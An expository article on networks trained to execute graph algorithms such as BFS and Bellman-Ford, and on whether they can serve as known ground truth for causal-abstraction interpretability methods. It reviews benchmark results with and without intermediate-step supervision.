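# Networks Trained to Execute Graph Algorithms as Ground Truth for Abstraction Claims

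## Graph algorithms, the networks that imitate them, and what it means to implement one

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the internal activity of a trained neural network to work out what procedure the network follows to produce its outputs. They often conclude that a network runs a particular algorithm. These claims are hard to check because nobody knows the real procedure for most networks. Researchers can therefore grade an interpretability method only on networks whose procedure they know from another source.

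A wrong verdict would matter, for example, when the claim is that a trained network searches internally, meaning that it generates several possible answers or plans and compares them before producing an output. A network that searches and one that recalls a fitting pattern may give identical outputs on familiar inputs but quite different ones on unfamiliar inputs. Telling them apart requires a method for examining their internals, and that method needs testing on networks for which it is already known whether they search.

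Neural algorithmic reasoning trains networks to carry out textbook algorithms, many of them on graphs. Researchers have trained networks to imitate breadth-first search, one of the simplest search algorithms, since at least 2019. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) calls the field a "natural testbed" for mechanistic interpretability. The field is attractive for this purpose because whoever trains the network chooses the algorithm, but it is less clear how much that choice determines about how the network works internally.

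### Two algorithms on one small graph

A graph is a set of nodes plus a set of edges that join pairs of them. An edge may have a weight, a number that can be thought of as a length. The example graph has four nodes, s, a, b and c, and four undirected edges: s–a with weight 2, s–b with weight 5, a–b with weight 1, and b–c with weight 2. Node s is the source, where both algorithms start.

Breadth-first search (BFS) finds the nodes that can be reached from the source, working outwards one edge at a time and ignoring edge weights. *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (Veličković, Ying and colleagues, 2019) trains networks on a version in which each node holds a single bit, which is 1 once the search has reached the node and 0 before. At the start, only the source, s, has a 1. In every step, a node switches to 1 if any of its neighbours has a 1, and it never switches back. Nodes a and b switch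 in step 1, and c switches in step 2.

Bellman-Ford finds the length of the shortest path from the source to every node. Each node v holds a number d_v, the best distance found so far, which starts at 0 for the source and at infinity everywhere else. In each step every node asks whether going through a neighbour u would be shorter than what it has:

new d_v = min( d_v , min over neighbours u of (d_u + w_uv) )

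Here w_uv is the weight of the edge between u and v. On the running graph the two algorithms go like this:

| After step | d_a | d_b | d_c | Nodes reached by BFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | s |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | ∞ | s, a, b |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | s, a, b, c |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | s, a, b, c |

In step 2, node b's value drops from 5, the length of its direct edge from s, to 2 + 1 = 3, the length of the route through a. Node c is updated in the same step, but it uses the value b held when the step began, so c gets 5 + 2 = 7. In step 3, c's value drops to 3 + 2 = 5, and a fourth step would change nothing. After k steps, each node holds the length of the shortest path from s that uses at most k edges, so 7 is the correct value for c after step 2.

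Bellman-Ford can also record, for each node, which neighbour supplied the winning offer. Veličković and colleagues treat this "predecessor" as the crucial output, because following the predecessors back from c (to b, then a, then s) recovers the path. On this graph all the predecessors are correct after step 2, one step before c has its final distance, so a check on the predecessors alone would miss the last step.

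A trace is a record of an algorithm's state after each step, such as the table above. A hint is one row of a trace used as a training target, and training on hints is called step-level supervision. An executor is a network trained to carry out a given algorithm, and its reference algorithm is the one that supplied its traces or answers. CLRS-30, the field's standard benchmark, covers thirty reference algorithms from a well-known textbook.

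An algorithm's name does not determine its trace. Textbooks usually present BFS with a queue: take the node at the front, mark its unvisited neighbours, and put them at the back. On the running graph, this version processes s, a, b and c one at a time, so it takes four steps, while the parallel version takes two. Textbook Bellman-Ford goes through the edges one by one and uses each improvement immediately, so a single pass over the four edges in the order listed earlier gives (2, 3, 5). The claim that a network runs Bellman-Ford can therefore be judged right or wrong only if it specifies a version. For most executors this is the parallel version, in which every node updates at once, because the networks also update every node at once.

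### A network with the same shape

A graph neural network keeps a vector of numbers at every node and revises all the vectors together, in rounds. In each round a node combines information from its neighbours and updates its own vector, a scheme that goes by the name of message passing. With h_v for the vector at node v, one round is

new h_v = U( h_v , ⊕ over neighbours u of M(h_u, w_uv) )

M is a small neural network that computes a message from the neighbour's vector and the edge weight. The symbol ⊕ stands for any way of pooling the messages that ignores their order, such as a sum, a mean or a minimum. U is another small network, which merges the pooled message with the node's old vector. Computer scientists studied this pattern long before anyone trained networks to follow it. In the LOCAL model of distributed computing, each node is a processor that exchanges messages with its neighbours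 in rounds. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, 2026) starts from this model.

When the pooling step takes a minimum, the network's computation corresponds almost exactly to Bellman-Ford. *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, Veličković's essay in The Gradient, sets out the general mapping. The right-hand column below applies it to node b in step 2, where b also sends itself a message over an imaginary edge of weight zero so that it can keep its old value.

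| Bellman-Ford | Message-passing network | Node b, step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each node has a distance d_u | Each node has a vector h_u | s has 0, a has 2, b has 5, c has ∞ |
| Add the edge: d_u + w_uv | Message function M | 5 from s, 3 from a, 5 from b itself, ∞ from c |
| Take the smallest | Pool by minimum | 3 |
| Store it as the new d_v | Update function U | b now has 3 |

The network has to learn only the addition in the second row and a plain copy in the last. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, strip this down to a network with five adjustable numbers:

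new x_v = σ( w2 · min over u of σ( W11 · x_u + W12 · w_uv + b1 ) + b2 )

The function σ replaces negative values with zero. If W11, W12 and w2 are 1 and b1 and b2 are 0, one round is exactly one step of Bellman-Ford. Other settings also work, as long as w2·W11 and w2·W12 equal 1 and w2·b1 + b2 equals 0. For example, with inner weights of 2 and an outer weight of one half, node b compares 10 with 6 where the algorithm compares 5 with 3, and the outer weight then halves the 6 to 3. Matching the network's internal values to the table therefore requires a translation rule, even for a network with only five parameters.

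Researchers call this kind of fit between a network's structure and an algorithm's steps algorithmic alignment, which is unrelated to aligning AI systems with human aims. The Gradient's essay reports an MIT team's theorem that a closer fit lets a network learn the task from fewer examples.

Real executors add an encoder and a decoder around the message passing. In the design of Veličković and colleagues, the encoder combines each node's current inputs (say, its reachability bit and its distance) with its previous hidden vector to produce a new vector. The processor then runs one round of message passing over the graph. The decoder converts each node's resulting vector into the values the algorithm uses, such as a bit, a distance or a predecessor. Parts of that output become input to the next step, and a small termination network determines whether to run another step. Each pass through this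 loop should turn one row of the table into the next.

Because the loop applies the same processor at every step, it can run for three steps on a graph of four nodes and for many more on a graph of a hundred, which a fixed stack of different layers cannot do. The encoder, decoder and termination network are all simple linear maps, so the processor does nearly all the computation. Several algorithms can also share one processor. Veličković and colleagues trained theirs on BFS and Bellman-Ford together, with 32 numbers per node to hold what both algorithms need.

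Two features of this design complicate the search for the algorithm inside the network. First, a distance can pass from one step to the next either as a decoded number that re-enters through the encoder or within the 32-number hidden vector. Second, the training targets constrain the decoded number directly, but they constrain the hidden vector only as far as the decoder needs.

The other is how to represent infinity. Veličković and colleagues use the length of the longest shortest path in the graph, plus one. On the running graph that is 6, which is smaller than the 7 that c should hold after step 2, so a run that starts from 6 would show c at 6, 6, 6 and then 5. Nerem and colleagues avoid this problem by using a number above the sum of all the weights, which here means anything over 10. Because the trace of Bellman-Ford depends on this convention, anyone comparing a network's states with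 a trace has to know which convention produced it.

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, are closely related to these networks. In a transformer's attention step, each position collects a weighted sum of vectors from every other position, with weights that depend on the vectors. This is message passing on a graph where every node neighbours every other. Veličković and colleagues tested attention-based processors too, some restricted to the edges of the input graph and one that also attended across pairs of nodes with no edge between them.

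The similarity has limits. Attention weights add up to one, so the output is a weighted average, which equals the minimum only when all the weight falls on the smallest offer. At node b in step 2, an even split between the offers from s and a would give 4, not 3. Veličković and colleagues tried two ways of forcing the weights to concentrate. Message passing also moves information only one edge per round, while a fully connected attention step lets c receive information directly from s or a. The edges are then just part of the input data, and the architecture doesn't force the network to go through the rows of the table in order.

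### The algorithm as a causal model

An executor could output every row of the table correctly and still compute it by some other means, and testing it on more inputs of the same sort would do little to reveal this. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) quantifies the problem using networks that solve a task on images of handwritten digits. Some of the networks rely on ink colour, which is always a reliable cue in these images. Every network scores at least 97.6% on held-out images, and the colour-reading networks score highest, at 100.0%. Yet the intended account of the computation mispredicts the results of 52% of the low-cost interventions, or experimental changes, made to the colour-reading networks.

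Causal abstraction is based on interventions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats an algorithm as a causal model consisting of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes it from other variables. Bellman-Ford fits this definition easily. Each node has one variable per row of the table, so d_b after step 2 depends on row 1 and on nothing later. The mechanism is the minimum formula.

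One can then override a variable's mechanism by setting its value by hand, and run the rest forward. If a's distance after step 1 is set to 1 instead of 2, the next rows become (1, 2, 7) and (1, 2, 4), and the false value persists because no real route to a is that short. If it is set to 4 instead, the edge from s restores it to 2 in the next step, and after step 4 the distances are back to (2, 3, 5). A test that raises distances may therefore find no effect on the final answer in a network that runs Bellman-Ford perfectly.

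A neural network is a causal model too, with neurons as variables. Causal abstraction is the relation that holds when interventions on the network and on the algorithm have matching effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard write the condition as

τ( Run(L_i) ) = Run( H_ω(i) )

L is the low-level system (the network), H is the high-level one (the algorithm), and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω maps i to the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates network states into algorithm states. Intervening on the network and then translating the result should give the same state as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm under it. On this account, a system implements a computation when this condition holds, relative to a choice of allowed translations.

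An alignment map is a proposed correspondence between parts of the network's state and variables of the algorithm. In the five-parameter network with doubled inner weights, the map for the pooled value is "divide by two". In larger networks a variable rarely sits in one neuron, so researchers usually let the map rotate the hidden vector first and then look for the variable along the new axes. It matters how much freedom the map has. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) recalls an earlier result that arbitrary non-linear maps can match any network to any algorithm, which makes the claim of a match empty.

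To test an alignment map, researchers use interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the base, and replace the aligned part of its state with the value that part takes on another input, the source. A Stanford AI Lab post explains this with a network that adds three numbers, an example that goes back to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021). The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the subtotal somewhere, and then adds the third.

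If the base is [1, 3, 5] and the source is [4, 5, 6], replacing the base's subtotal of 4 with the source's subtotal of 9 makes the algorithm output 9 + 5 = 14. If the same swap at the suspected location makes the network output 14, that is one piece of evidence for the hypothesis. A network that adds the last two numbers first would also correctly output 9 on the unaltered base, but swapping its subtotal would make it output 1 + 11 = 12.

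Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which network and algorithm agree:

IIA = (1/n) · Σ over n pairs (b, s) of [ N(b ← s) = A(b ← s) ]

N(b ← s) is the network's output on base b after the aligned part of its state is replaced with that part from its run on source s. A(b ← s) is the algorithm's output after the same swap in the matching variable, and the square bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if not. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define IIA more generally, as an average over any chosen distribution of interventions. They also point out that IIA equals ordinary accuracy if base and source are always the same input.

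The test depends heavily on the choice of pairs. If c lies two edges from the source in both graphs, its distance after step 1 is infinite in both. Swapping that value changes nothing, and a network gets credit for agreeing without having done anything. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) address this by singling out "impactful" pairs, where the swap should change the algorithm's output. Unlike most networks, an executor decodes its state after every step, so a tester can compare all the later rows of the trace, not only the last.

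A high IIA still does not prove that a network implements an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number ("the key is", "the keys are"). They add a neuron that registers the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the model's behaviour. They then choose an alignment map that looks along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls verb number. Swapping in the value from a sentence about a woman shifts activity along both, and the verb changes from "is" to "are". Based on this test, one would wrongly conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose the verb's number.

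Sutter and colleagues call these parasite features. They show that distributed alignment search, which learns the alignment map by gradient descent, finds them in practice on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, even when the map must be linear. In the thought experiment, we can confidently call the result spurious because somebody put the dead neuron there and knows it does nothing. In other cases, we can only do so if we already know how the network computes its answer.

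### Three candidates for the right answer

The algorithm whose steps a network was trained on is the obvious candidate for ground truth, but the network may not implement it. Every executor with step-level supervision has such an algorithm, and it is probably what most people have in mind when they call these networks a testbed. The training loss scores only decoded outputs on training graphs, not hidden vectors, and The Gradient's essay warns that graph networks can easily learn "clever hacks" that sidestep the procedure they are supposed to imitate.

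An executor is faithful when its internal states and transitions, as well as its answers, match those of the reference algorithm. Training on traces makes this more likely but does not guarantee it. If an interpretability method then identifies a different algorithm, the method may be wrong, or the network may have learned something other than the reference algorithm. The training record is not enough to determine which.

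A proof about the weights would remove that ambiguity. Nerem and colleagues prove that if a minimum-pooling network's loss on a small set of hand-picked graphs is close enough to its lowest possible value, the network reproduces a fixed number of Bellman-Ford steps on graphs of any size, with an error proportional to the remaining gap. The loss includes a penalty for every non-zero parameter, and this penalty rules out other solutions. As Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues observe, the proof does not guarantee that ordinary training will reach such a low loss, though Nerem and colleagues find in experiments that it does.

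Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues train small networks on the individual instructions that a single node follows, then use an ensemble of them as the update function of a graph network. They prove that this graph network can, with high probability, execute BFS, Bellman-Ford and other algorithms without error. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, limited numerical precision and a limit on how many neighbours a node may have.

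The remaining candidate is an algorithm deliberately built into the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues choose by hand the weights of a small network that takes two pairs of shapes and determines whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or differ in both. They state in advance which neurons represent which variable. The right answer is therefore known, and a method that misses it has failed.

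Such a handmade network does not resemble a trained one. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that learned the same task by gradient descent. The same simple algorithm describes it, but a search found no groups of neurons that correspond to the algorithm's variables, and the match appeared only after a rotation of the hidden layer. A method that examines neurons one by one would succeed on the handmade network but fail on the trained one.

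## Training with and without the algorithm's intermediate steps

Step-level supervision is the main reason to expect an executor to work like its reference algorithm. Researchers can measure its effect by training the same network twice, once on the whole trace and once on the final answers alone. Several groups have done this since 2019, but they mostly compare how often the two networks get the final answer right on graphs larger than the training graphs. The results are therefore much more informative about accuracy than about what happens inside the network.

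### An early comparison on shortest paths

Veličković and colleagues (2019) made such a comparison when training one processor on BFS and Bellman-Ford together. They generated 20-node graphs from seven families, including grids, trees and random graphs, and tested on graphs of up to 100 nodes. At every step, the loss compared all the decoded outputs and the stopping decision with the trace. Their best network took the maximum over messages, which works as a minimum if the messages carry negated distances. The table gives the share of nodes with the right predecessor at the end of the run.

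| Training targets | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of BFS and Bellman-Ford | 96.8% | 93.9% | 88.8% |
| Steps of Bellman-Ford only | 78.3% | 77.5% | 81.1% |
| Final predecessors only | 95.6% | 85.9% | 78.8% |

Training on the steps of both algorithms made almost no difference at the training size, but it improved results by ten points on graphs five times larger. Training on the steps of Bellman-Ford alone gave worse results than training on final predecessors at 20 and 50 nodes, and only slightly better results at 100. One plausible reason is that the BFS bit marks which nodes have a real distance, and without it the network has to recognise the placeholder for infinity by its size.

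The choice of pooling mattered more than the hints. With the same targets for both algorithms, a network that averaged its messages fell from 93.2% at 20 nodes to 43.9% at 100.

### The CLRS benchmark

For a few years each group built its own graphs and reported its own metrics, which made results hard to compare. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) introduced a common set of tasks. It started from 94 algorithms and data structures in *Introduction to Algorithms*, the textbook by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein (CLRS), and kept 30. It left out problems with no known efficient exact solution, algorithms that allocate new memory as they run, and tasks whose answer is a number, since networks represent numbers in different ways and a fair score is hard to define. Twelve of the 30 algorithms work on graphs and four sort lists. The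 others search lists, match strings, schedule tasks, solve geometry problems or do dynamic programming.

The benchmark represents every problem as a graph, with one node per number for sorting and one node per character for string matching. Most of its processors send messages between all pairs of nodes and treat the edges of the input graph as extra data. Each node also has a position between 0 and 1, and algorithms break ties in favour of the node with the lower position.

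Because numerical answers are excluded, the answer to a shortest-path problem is a set of pointers, one from each node to its predecessor. Distances appear only as hints and do not count toward the final score. A network can therefore get a perfect score on Bellman-Ford without producing a correct distance.

Each hint's type determines its loss. A scalar, such as a distance, uses squared error. A mask, which is a yes-or-no value, uses binary cross-entropy. A pointer uses cross-entropy over all the nodes it could point to. BFS has two hints per node, a mask for whether the search has reached it and a pointer to its predecessor. Bellman-Ford has three: the distance, the predecessor pointer, and a mask that stands in for infinity, so no large placeholder number is needed.

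In the running example, after step 2 of Bellman-Ford, the hints for node c are a distance of 7, a mask marking it as reached, and a pointer to node b. The hints for b are a distance of 3, the same mask, and a pointer to node a. Under BFS, b points to s, because BFS ignores weights and reaches b directly from the source. The two algorithms' final answers on this graph differ only in b's pointer.

The hints are also shorter than a step-by-step record of the textbook code. When a loop scans all of a node's neighbours for the best one, Veličković and colleagues (2022) record only the loop's result, since a network can examine all neighbours at once. They try to make each hint predictable from the previous one with a single round of message passing.

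The training loss adds the loss on the final answer to the loss on the hints. In the form that Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, use, it is

L = L_out + (1 / (K·T)) · Σ over steps t · Σ over hints k of ℓ_k( predicted hint k at step t , true hint k at step t )

K is the number of hints (3 for Bellman-Ford), T is the number of steps, and ℓ_k is the loss for the hint's type. Training without hints uses only L_out. Because the hint term is an average, each step counts for less when the trace is long. When training one processor on all 30 algorithms, Ibarz and colleagues cut long traces into chunks of 16 steps. This changed the balance between the two terms, and average accuracy rose significantly.

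The standard training set for each algorithm has 1,000 runs on inputs with 16 nodes, and the test set has 32 runs on inputs with 64 nodes. Most graph tasks use random graphs in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to be joined by an edge. The score is the micro-F1, which for pointers equals the share of nodes whose predicted pointer is correct.

In the first results, a plain message-passing network scored above 90% on nearly all the tasks at 16 nodes but averaged 51.0% at 64. Its 64-node scores were 99.9% on BFS and 92.0% on Bellman-Ford, but only 6.5% on depth-first search.

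Even a network trained without hints usually receives some information from the reference algorithm. In the original setup, the length of the algorithm's true trace determines how many rounds the processor runs, including at test time. Networks trained without hints on the same sorting problem score between 68.5% and 81.3%, depending on which sorting algorithm supplied the number of rounds.

### Teacher forcing and running on one's own predictions

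At test time the network has no trace, so the hints it decodes at one step become its input at the next. Training can instead use teacher forcing, which feeds the network the correct hints from the trace at each step, regardless of what it predicted.

Suppose that after step 2 of the running example the network decodes b's distance as 3.4 instead of 3. With teacher forcing, step 3 starts from the correct value, so the network learns to compute c's distance as 3 + 2. Without it, step 3 starts from 3.4, so an otherwise perfect step gives c a distance of 5.4 instead of the target 5. Such errors can grow over a long run.

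Veličković and colleagues (2022) used teacher forcing with probability 0.5 at each step, giving the network the correct hints instead of its own predictions. Without this, the losses on scalar hints tended to grow without limit along the run. Ibarz and colleagues fixed the instability mainly by using smaller initial weights for scalar hints and capping the size of gradient updates, and then removed teacher forcing. They argue that a network used to correct hints becomes overconfident in them and copes badly at test time, when its own hints are slightly wrong. Putting teacher forcing back hurt the sorting algorithms and Kruskal's algorithm for minimum spanning trees, though it helped one string-matching task.

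Triplet-GMPNN was also trained on graphs of mixed sizes. It adds gates that let a node keep its old state, and messages that update a vector for each pair of nodes. Its average score over all 30 algorithms was 76.0%, compared with 52.3% for the best earlier network. The score on Bellman-Ford rose from 93.0% to 97.4%, and on depth-first search from 13.4% to 47.8%.

The distinction also matters when executors serve as ground truth. A network may make each transition correctly when it starts from the right state but still diverge from the algorithm when it starts from a state it produced itself. *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* (2026) tests the same language model on reference states and on states that result from its own earlier actions.

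### What hints add to accuracy

*Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) compared training with and without hints, the algorithm's intermediate steps, on all 30 algorithms in the original benchmark. Hints lowered the average score for each of the three processors tested.

| Processor | With hints | Without hints | Algorithms on which hints helped |
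|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing between all nodes | 51.0% | 60.0% | 8 of 30 |
| Pointer graph network | 52.3% | 57.0% | 10 of 30 |
| Graph attention network | 44.7% | 49.5% | 14 of 30 |

The table is weaker evidence against hints than it looks. Its averages with hints come from the original benchmark paper, where training used teacher forcing half the time, and Ibarz and colleagues later found that teacher forcing hurts. The table therefore partly measures a bad way of using hints. It still convinced Mahdavi and colleagues to stop using hints for the rest of their work.

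Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, explain the small effect differently. By then, executors received the original input again at every step, which made them much more robust over long runs, so hints had less to add. Training networks to predict the hints made them follow the trace better but improved the final answer much less.

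Their own method, Hint-ReLIC, relies on the observation that an algorithm takes the same next step on many different inputs. Bubble sort starts on both [2, 1, 3] and [2, 1, 5, 3] by comparing 2 with 1 and swapping them. On [2, 5, 1, 3] it would compare 2 with 5 and leave them in place. Graph algorithms behave similarly. If the running example gained a fifth node attached only to c, step 2 of Bellman-Ford would still give a, b and c the same distances and predecessors, because the new node's distance would be infinite before that step.

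Hint-ReLIC turns this into a training signal:

1. Take a training input and a step of its trace.
2. Enlarge the input in a way that leaves that step unchanged, for example by adding nodes that the algorithm would not touch yet.
3. Run the network on both inputs.
4. Train it so that its internal representation of the correct hint (say, "c's predecessor is b") is similar on the two inputs, and different from its representation of every wrong hint (such as "c's predecessor is a").

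This loss replaces the usual one for predicting the next hint. The network also receives extra hints that reverse every pointer, so each node has information about which nodes point to it as well as which node it points to.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, instead tried to improve training on answers alone. They noticed that removing hints normally changes the network as well as the loss. A network with hints decodes and re-encodes them at every step, which amounts to an additional round of computation that the standard version without hints lacks. They restored this loop without giving it any targets. They also removed node positions from tasks whose answers don't depend on them, and tied the number of rounds to the size of the input instead of to a particular algorithm.

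All the networks in the next table are versions of Triplet-GMPNN, and the scores are for inputs of 64 nodes.

| Algorithm | Answers only | Hints as targets | Hint-ReLIC | Answers only, modified by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFS | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Bellman-Ford | 93.3% | 96.7% | 95.5% | 95.3% |
| Dijkstra | 95.0% | 93.4% | 97.7% | 97.0% |
| Shortest paths in acyclic graphs | 97.6% | 88.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
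| Floyd-Warshall (all-pairs shortest paths) | 40.8% | 46.5% | 72.2% | 42.2% |
| Depth-first search | 33.9% | 39.7% | – | 34.5% |
| Topological sort | 84.3% | 87.3% | 96.6% | 94.6% |
| Strongly connected components | 57.6% | 38.5% | 76.8% | 66.4% |
| Articulation points | 82.0% | 88.9% | 98.5% | 94.6% |
| Bridges | 95.6% | 93.8% | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Minimum spanning tree, Kruskal | 92.3% | 91.2% | 96.0% | 92.9% |
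| Minimum spanning tree, Prim | 85.3% | 87.6% | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| Insertion sort | 77.3% | 75.3% | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Bubble sort | 81.3% | 79.9% | 92.9% | 90.7% |
| Quicksort | 71.6% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 90.7% |
| Heapsort | 68.5% | 32.1% | 95.2% | 90.7% |
| Binary search | 93.2% | 74.6% | 89.7% | 85.3% |
| Minimum | 99.2% | 97.8% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

Predicting hints as plain targets gave lower scores than training without hints on 12 of the 18 algorithms, and it cut the heapsort score by more than half. Some of the other gaps are small enough to be noise. Hint-ReLIC scored higher than the standard network without hints on 15 of the 17 algorithms that have a Hint-ReLIC score, with the largest gains on Floyd-Warshall, strongly connected components and sorting. The modified network without hints scored higher than plain hint prediction on 14 of the 18 algorithms, but well below Hint-ReLIC on Floyd-Warshall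 and strongly connected components.

I/O-only training improved again where Rodionov and Prokhorenkova knew in advance which inputs must lead to the same steps. Any comparison-based sorting algorithm treats [3, 1, 2] and [30, 10, 20] identically, because their elements are in the same relative order. A loss that makes the network's states similar on such pairs raised the sorting score to 98.7%, above Hint-ReLIC. The same idea barely changed the minimum spanning tree scores, and the two researchers could not find a useful version of it for shortest paths.

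Rodionov and Prokhorenkova argue that hints can hurt because they impose an order of steps that doesn't suit the network. They trained one network on insertion sort with hints and one without, and tracked when each settled on its final pointers for lists of 64 numbers. The network with hints partly kept the algorithm's one-item-at-a-time order. The network without hints had almost all its final pointers after the first few rounds, so it had not learned textbook insertion sort.

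The four columns are nearly the same for BFS (99.0% to 99.9%) and Bellman-Ford (93.3% to 96.7%), the simplest test cases for interpretability. These scores don't show which networks were trained on the algorithm's intermediate steps.

### Breadth-first against depth-first search

Depth-first search follows one path as far as it goes, then backs up to the most recent node that still has an unvisited neighbour. The version in CLRS always tries the neighbour with the lowest position first. BFS looks similar but can process a whole layer of nodes at once, while depth-first search has to take nodes one by one.

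In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) compared the two, along with Bellman-Ford, using graph attention networks. They repeated the baseline at least 128 times to see how much the results varied by chance, then trained again without traces. The table gives the mean over runs, with the best run in brackets. The last row is for the graph attention network from the original benchmark, which was trained with hints.

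| Training | BFS | Bellman-Ford | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|
| With traces | 94.8% (99.7%) | 86.6% (92.2%) | 11.8% (21.0%) |
| Without traces | 98.7% (100.0%) | 90.1% (91.8%) | 16.5% (20.6%) |
| With traces, original benchmark | 99.0% | 87.9% | 11.8% |

The safer reading of the table is that traces make little difference to accuracy for BFS and Bellman-Ford, and that depth-first search fails either way with this kind of network. Mean accuracy is about four points lower with traces on each algorithm, but the first row pools runs with several training settings, such as with and without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Saldyt and Kambhampati say that this pooling lowers the means for BFS and Bellman-Ford and widens the spread. Compared with the original benchmark's figures, accuracy without traces is 0.3 points lower on BFS and 2.2 points higher on Bellman-Ford. The best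 runs with and without traces are within half a point of each other on all three algorithms.

Traces for depth-first search are longer and more complicated than those for BFS, which could explain the accuracy gap. Saldyt and Kambhampati tested the effect of length by training on BFS with an artificially sequential trace that adds one neighbour at a time, and accuracy stayed at 92.9%. They tested the effect of complexity by cutting the hints for depth-first search down to the ones BFS has, predecessors and visited nodes, leaving out the visiting times, the stack and the current edge. Accuracy stayed at 11.7%.

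The length control is less decisive than the complexity control, because a parallel algorithm can still solve a BFS problem in a few rounds however long the trace is. A network could therefore do well on sequential BFS by ignoring the sequence. Saldyt and Kambhampati attribute the remaining gap to networks generally learning shallow parallel algorithms more easily than sequential ones.

Other results show that networks can learn depth-first search. According to *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025), the reversed pointers in Hint-ReLIC's hints enable 100% accuracy on it at 64 nodes. On the same benchmark, training without hints has produced 16.5% for Saldyt and Kambhampati, 31.7% for Mahdavi and colleagues and 34.5% for Rodionov and Prokhorenkova. Depth-first search is the clearest case in which hints matter, but the result depends on which hints are used, as Triplet-GMPNN scored less than 50%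 with the standard ones.

### Current scores

*Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent average. It keeps hints as targets but changes the encoder. An additional loss trains the encoder to produce vectors from which the current hints can be recovered. A second version hides some hints and trains the encoder to fill them in from the rest. For example, if a node in depth-first search has a discovery time but no finishing time, the search must still be working on its descendants.

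Huang and colleagues' first version raised the average score over the 30 algorithms from 83.6% for their own Triplet-GMPNN baseline to 87.1%, and hiding hints raised it to 88.4%. Graph algorithms averaged 94.7%, and depth-first search went from about 60% to nearly 100% with the first version. The 88.4% takes the best of five settings for how many hints to hide, which inflates it somewhat. Huang and colleagues also describe their score as an average over all hints at each step, so it may not be comparable with scores for final answers alone.

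Some specialised executors do better on a narrower range of tasks. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) cites an executor with discrete node states that achieved perfect scores on larger inputs for several graph algorithms.

### Different procedures with the same answers

A network with high node accuracy can still get many graphs wrong. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* describes existing networks as having high node accuracy but poor graph accuracy on Bellman-Ford. It estimates the share of fully correct graphs by raising node accuracy to the power of the number of nodes, which gives about 18% for Triplet-GMPNN's 97.4% on 64 nodes. The estimate assumes that errors at different nodes are independent, which seems roughly right for Bellman-Ford. In one test with 32 nodes, Mahdavi and colleagues measured 99.5% of nodes and 84.9% of graphs correct, and the formula predicts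 84.6% of graphs.

A network can also score well by using a shortcut. A bridge is an edge whose removal splits a connected part of the graph in two, like b–c in the running example. A network from Mahdavi and colleagues scored over 98% at finding bridges in the benchmark's test graphs. Nearly all of these bridges were in chains hanging off a larger cluster, like b–c, so the researchers built a harder test from pairs of graphs. In one graph, a single edge joins two clusters and is therefore a bridge. In the other, a second edge also joins them, so the first is no longer a bridge. The network classified the first edge correctly in both graphs for 7 of 1,000 pairs (0.7%), where guessing would give 25%.

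Similarly, a depth-first search network that was perfect on 16-node graphs failed on graphs made of the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph. Only the node positions changed, running from 0 to 0.25 instead of from 0 to 1. Depth-first search only compares positions, so rescaling them should make no difference.

Training data does not determine which procedure a network learns, even when the network fits the data almost perfectly. Mahdavi and colleagues trained several networks to find the order of multiplying matrices that takes the fewest operations, and all reached 99.5% on inputs of the training size. On larger inputs, some scored about 60% and others about 80%, and the results varied widely even between runs that began from the same initial weights.

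A perfect score at every size would still not show which algorithm a network uses. The four sorting algorithms in CLRS always give the same output for the same list. In the long table above, the modified network without hints has the same score in all four sorting rows because it is a single model, and its accuracy gives no more reason to call it a bubble sort than a heapsort. Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman-Ford also give the same output whenever the shortest paths are unique and no weight is negative, and BFS and depth-first search give the same output on every tree.

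This makes it risky to treat benchmark scores as evidence about how a network reasons. *Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search* (2026), which uses CLRS to evaluate network designs proposed by a language model, treats success on it as evidence that a network solves problems in a way consistent with the target algorithm's computation. Veličković and colleagues (2022) were more careful when they introduced the benchmark, warning that a small set of inputs and outputs may not be enough to identify the underlying algorithm. They gave this as one reason for providing hints.

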